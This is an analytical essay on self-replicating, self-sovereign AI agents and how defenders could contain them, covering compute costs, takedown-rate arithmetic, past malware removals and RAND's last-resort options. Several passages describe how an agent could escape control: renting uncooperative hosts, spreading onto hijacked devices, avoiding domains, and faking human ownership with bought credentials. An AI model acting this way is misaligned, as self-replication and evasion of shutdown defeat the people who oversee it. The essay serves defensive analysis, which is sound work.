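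Breaking into a new machine is the hardest part to reproduce outside a laboratory, and an agent that rents its machines doesn't need to do it. Air and colleagues mention an earlier test by other researchers, in which a much older open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the new machine. This result is probably more relevant to a self-sovereign agent with money, though whether the agent can get the money is a harder question.

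### Computing costs as a brake

Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that the cost of computing is the only limit inherent in AI that keeps agents from multiplying endlessly, and that people will have to devise most of the others.

This brake could be strong. Suppose a new copy costs $100 to set up, and each existing copy earns $7 a day more than it spends. If 1,000 copies pool their money, they have $7,000 a day, enough to set up 70 more, and their number doubles roughly every ten days. If higher running costs or competition cut each copy's surplus by $7 a day, growth stops, even if nobody has found a single copy. If honest online work pays as poorly as Ball expects, lawful agents would multiply slowly, but criminal ones could spread faster.

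The brake fails if the agent steals its computing power. Some of the hijacked machines in a botnet could run a small model at their owners' expense. In October, Anthropic warned that cheap, freely available models may be only months away from spreading by themselves across devices such as smart TVs and ovens (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). In Anthropic's experiments, models with under 30 billion parameters could replicate but struggled to complete the whole process (Reuters, 2026, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*). Anthropic said that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*).

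In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. This is partly right, since the Mirai botnet of 2016 spread through hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers without any AI. But Mirai's copies all worked in the same way, while a model could look for a different weakness in each device. For now, an agent has to choose between strong models that need expensive hardware and weak ones that can be hidden almost anywhere. This tradeoff limits agents less as small models improve.

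### Where outsiders can intervene

Outsiders can act against an agent through the companies it depends on, often without knowing who released it.

Cloud providers have the most direct power, because they can switch off a rented machine within minutes. Qu and colleagues suggest that providers watch for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing. An account that rents a machine, copies a large file to it and immediately rents another would deserve a closer look, though plenty of legitimate software does this. An agent that runs a large model has relatively few hosts to choose from, since most small hosting companies don't own suitable chips.

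Some self-sovereign agents might buy answers from a model provider instead of running a model themselves. They could then copy only their own code and memory, which are small and easy to move. The provider could disable every copy that relied on it if it could tell the copies apart from other customers. A hostile operator can avoid this risk by using open weights, but the copies may then download those weights from a public site. In Palisade's tests, some agents downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine, so a company that hosts weights may see signs of an outbreak.

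Cutting off an agent's money is a slower way to stop it. Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet, but the issuers of many stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze the coins in it. Exchanges can also refuse to convert an agent's money or to list its tokens. An agent with prepaid computing will keep running until its next bill, and a hostile operator can pay from another account. Hu and Fangting point out that when an agent on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain, runs out of money, it merely pauses, and anyone can revive it years later by sending more. They also note that in 2016, stopping one faulty program on the Ethereum blockchain required a disputed change to the entire network.

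Revoking credentials is fast and doesn't require anyone to find the hardware. It closes the accounts the agent has stolen or opened, but the agent keeps running and can look for new ones. Revocation can therefore protect victims while other people work on shutting the agent down.

If an agent sells services through a website, or its copies use a fixed address to find each other, a court can order the company that manages the domain to redirect it to investigators, who then see which machines try to connect. In May 2017, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins halted the WannaCry worm by registering a domain name that the worm checked before spreading. But the Conficker worm of 2008 generated 250 possible domain names a day, and a later version generated 50,000, so defenders had to block names in bulk. An agent could also manage without a domain. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through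 a package server and ordinary storage areas.

### How fast defenders have to be

Qu and colleagues reduce persistence to a race, in which a population of copies survives if new ones appear faster than defenders remove them:

> λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

The epidemic threshold for computer viruses follows the same logic. If the number of copies doubles every ten days, it grows at a rate of ln 2 / 10, or 6.9% a day. Defenders therefore have to remove about 7% of the copies every day just to stop the growth. Starting from 1,000 copies, different removal rates give the following results.

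| Share removed per day | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 512,000 |
| 5% | about 1,790 | about 5,690 |
| 6.9% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | about 400 | about 63 |
| 20% | about 20 | Probably none |

At a removal rate of 7% a day, a copy lasts about two weeks on average before somebody stops it. That rate seems achievable, given that attribution in July took nine days. But defenders have less time if copies double faster. Palisade's chain of copies took about 54 minutes per step. If copies could double that fast in the real world, defenders would have to stop the average copy within about 77 minutes, which is too little time to get a court order.

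Responding early helps defenders more than responding fast later. Removing 7% of the copies each day means removing about 70 a day at the start. If nobody acts for 60 days, there are 64,000 copies, and defenders have to remove more than 4,400 a day to reach the same 7%.

The calculation also assumes that defenders can reach every copy. Suppose 40% of hosting capacity belongs to companies that ignore removal requests, and copies spread at random. Even if all the other hosts remove their copies instantly, the number of copies at the uncooperative hosts still doubles every 25 days. If the agent learns to rent only from those hosts, the doubling time falls back to ten days. Pressuring a few uncooperative hosts may therefore slow the spread more than faster removal everywhere else.

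### Acting on other people's machines

When an agent or a worm takes over computers and their owners do nothing, someone else may be tempted to clean them without the owners' permission. The best-known attempt is the Welchia worm of August 2003. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, a harmful worm that had begun spreading a week earlier. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw, restarted the computer and searched for others to infect.

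The Welchia worm's search for new computers produced so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in systems, among others. The worm patched many machines, but its author had no permission, had not tested it on the networks it would enter, and could not recall it once it was released.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has since removed malware from private computers much more carefully. In early 2021, attackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Many owners removed them, but hundreds in the United States did not. In April, a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete the remaining web shells without asking the owners first. The FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete the shell. It did not patch the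 servers or look for other malware, so the owners still had to do both.

The second operation, which the Justice Department announced in January 2025, removed a version of PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,258 US computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had gained access to a server that controlled the program. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested that the command did no other damage, then sent it under warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania.

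In both operations, investigators knew exactly which program they were removing, had a reliable way to reach it, and used a command that could not spread. A court limited what they could do and where. These are good conditions for acting on an agent that has hijacked other people's machines, but they would be harder to meet. The agent might have no delete command, each copy might have changed its own code, and it might respond to the removal by moving to other machines. A file of model weights is large and fairly easy to recognise. Finding one on a smart TV would help identify the agent, because no owner would have put it there, but finding one on a rented server would prove little, because thousands of lawful customers use the same open-weight models.

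A US warrant doesn't authorise searches of computers abroad, so a worldwide operation would need many countries to act within days. They could agree in advance on what evidence is sufficient and who sends the command.

### RAND's assessment of last resorts

If an agent had spread around the world and threatened human survival, governments might consider far more destructive measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice.

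One option for stopping such an agent is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a single detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse, and metal siding without windows can reduce it tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer finds that this option may not be viable.

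Another is to shut down the internet, for which he considers three methods:

- Backbone companies could withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks. The US would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based elsewhere.
- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the domain name system, could turn them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the US, so this is more feasible. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use numerical addresses instead.
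- Workers could physically disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. There are over 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, too many to cut them all. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

All three would at best contain the agent. People would then have to find and remove its copies without using the internet, while hospitals, banks and utilities struggled to operate.

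The last option is to release specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the rogue AI's machines and use up its computing power, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work, but calls them highly speculative. A hunter under tight human control may be too weak to win, but giving it more freedom risks creating a second rogue AI. Its owners could give it whole data centres, though, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. Welchia is a discouraging precedent, because it caused harm while doing what its author apparently intended.

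Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. He therefore considers prevention especially important, and says countries should plan together before a crisis. He was assessing an extreme scenario and deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be the obvious choice against an agent with a few dozen copies.

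### Making lawful behaviour pay

Ball and Joseph doubt that suppression alone can succeed, and both want to give self-sovereign agents a reason to behave. Joseph compares this to corporate personhood. A company can own property and sign contracts, and in return it pays taxes and answers to courts. He would ask which rights people could accept giving an agent, and which obligations the agent would find worth accepting in exchange. His reason is administrative convenience, and it doesn't depend on whether agents are conscious. Ball compares agents to species in an ecosystem, where some live at others' expense and some are useful to others by pursuing their own survival. He thinks institutions will largely determine which kind prevails.

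Incentives could work on an agent that wants to keep running, even if it cares about nothing else. Suppose lawful work leaves an agent with $7 a day and crime leaves it with $20, but a criminal agent has a 7% chance each day of being detected, after which nobody will deal with it. A criminal agent can expect to earn about $286 before it is detected. A lawful agent earns more than that in six weeks and can keep earning. An agent that plans far enough ahead should therefore choose lawful work if it is available. The best argument against banning all self-sovereign agents is that a ban would remove this option.

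The result depends heavily on detection. If the daily chance of detection falls to 0.7%, a criminal agent can expect about $2,860, and lawful work takes more than a year to catch up. The result also depends on the agent being unable to return under a new name. Ball's persistent identifiers are meant to prevent that, but Hu and Fangting imagine how an agent could evade a rule requiring every agent to have a human owner. It would buy identity credentials, pay people to pass the checks on its behalf, and register an owner who doesn't exist.

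Qu and colleagues recognise that legal personhood could also let somebody release an agent, profit from its crimes and leave the agent to take the blame. They would allow an agent to be sued or fined and its funds to be seized, and would consider requiring it to carry insurance. People who enabled or benefited from its release would also remain liable. Keeping them liable seems necessary, because otherwise a hostile operator could escape responsibility by declaring the agent independent.

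Coexistence therefore depends on enforcement. An agent has little reason to accept obligations if nobody can identify it, freeze its money or shut it down, and those are largely the powers that Joseph doubts anyone will have. But for incentives to work, the authorities would only need to catch enough agents to make crime pay less than lawful work. They could then concentrate on the agents that broke the law anyway.
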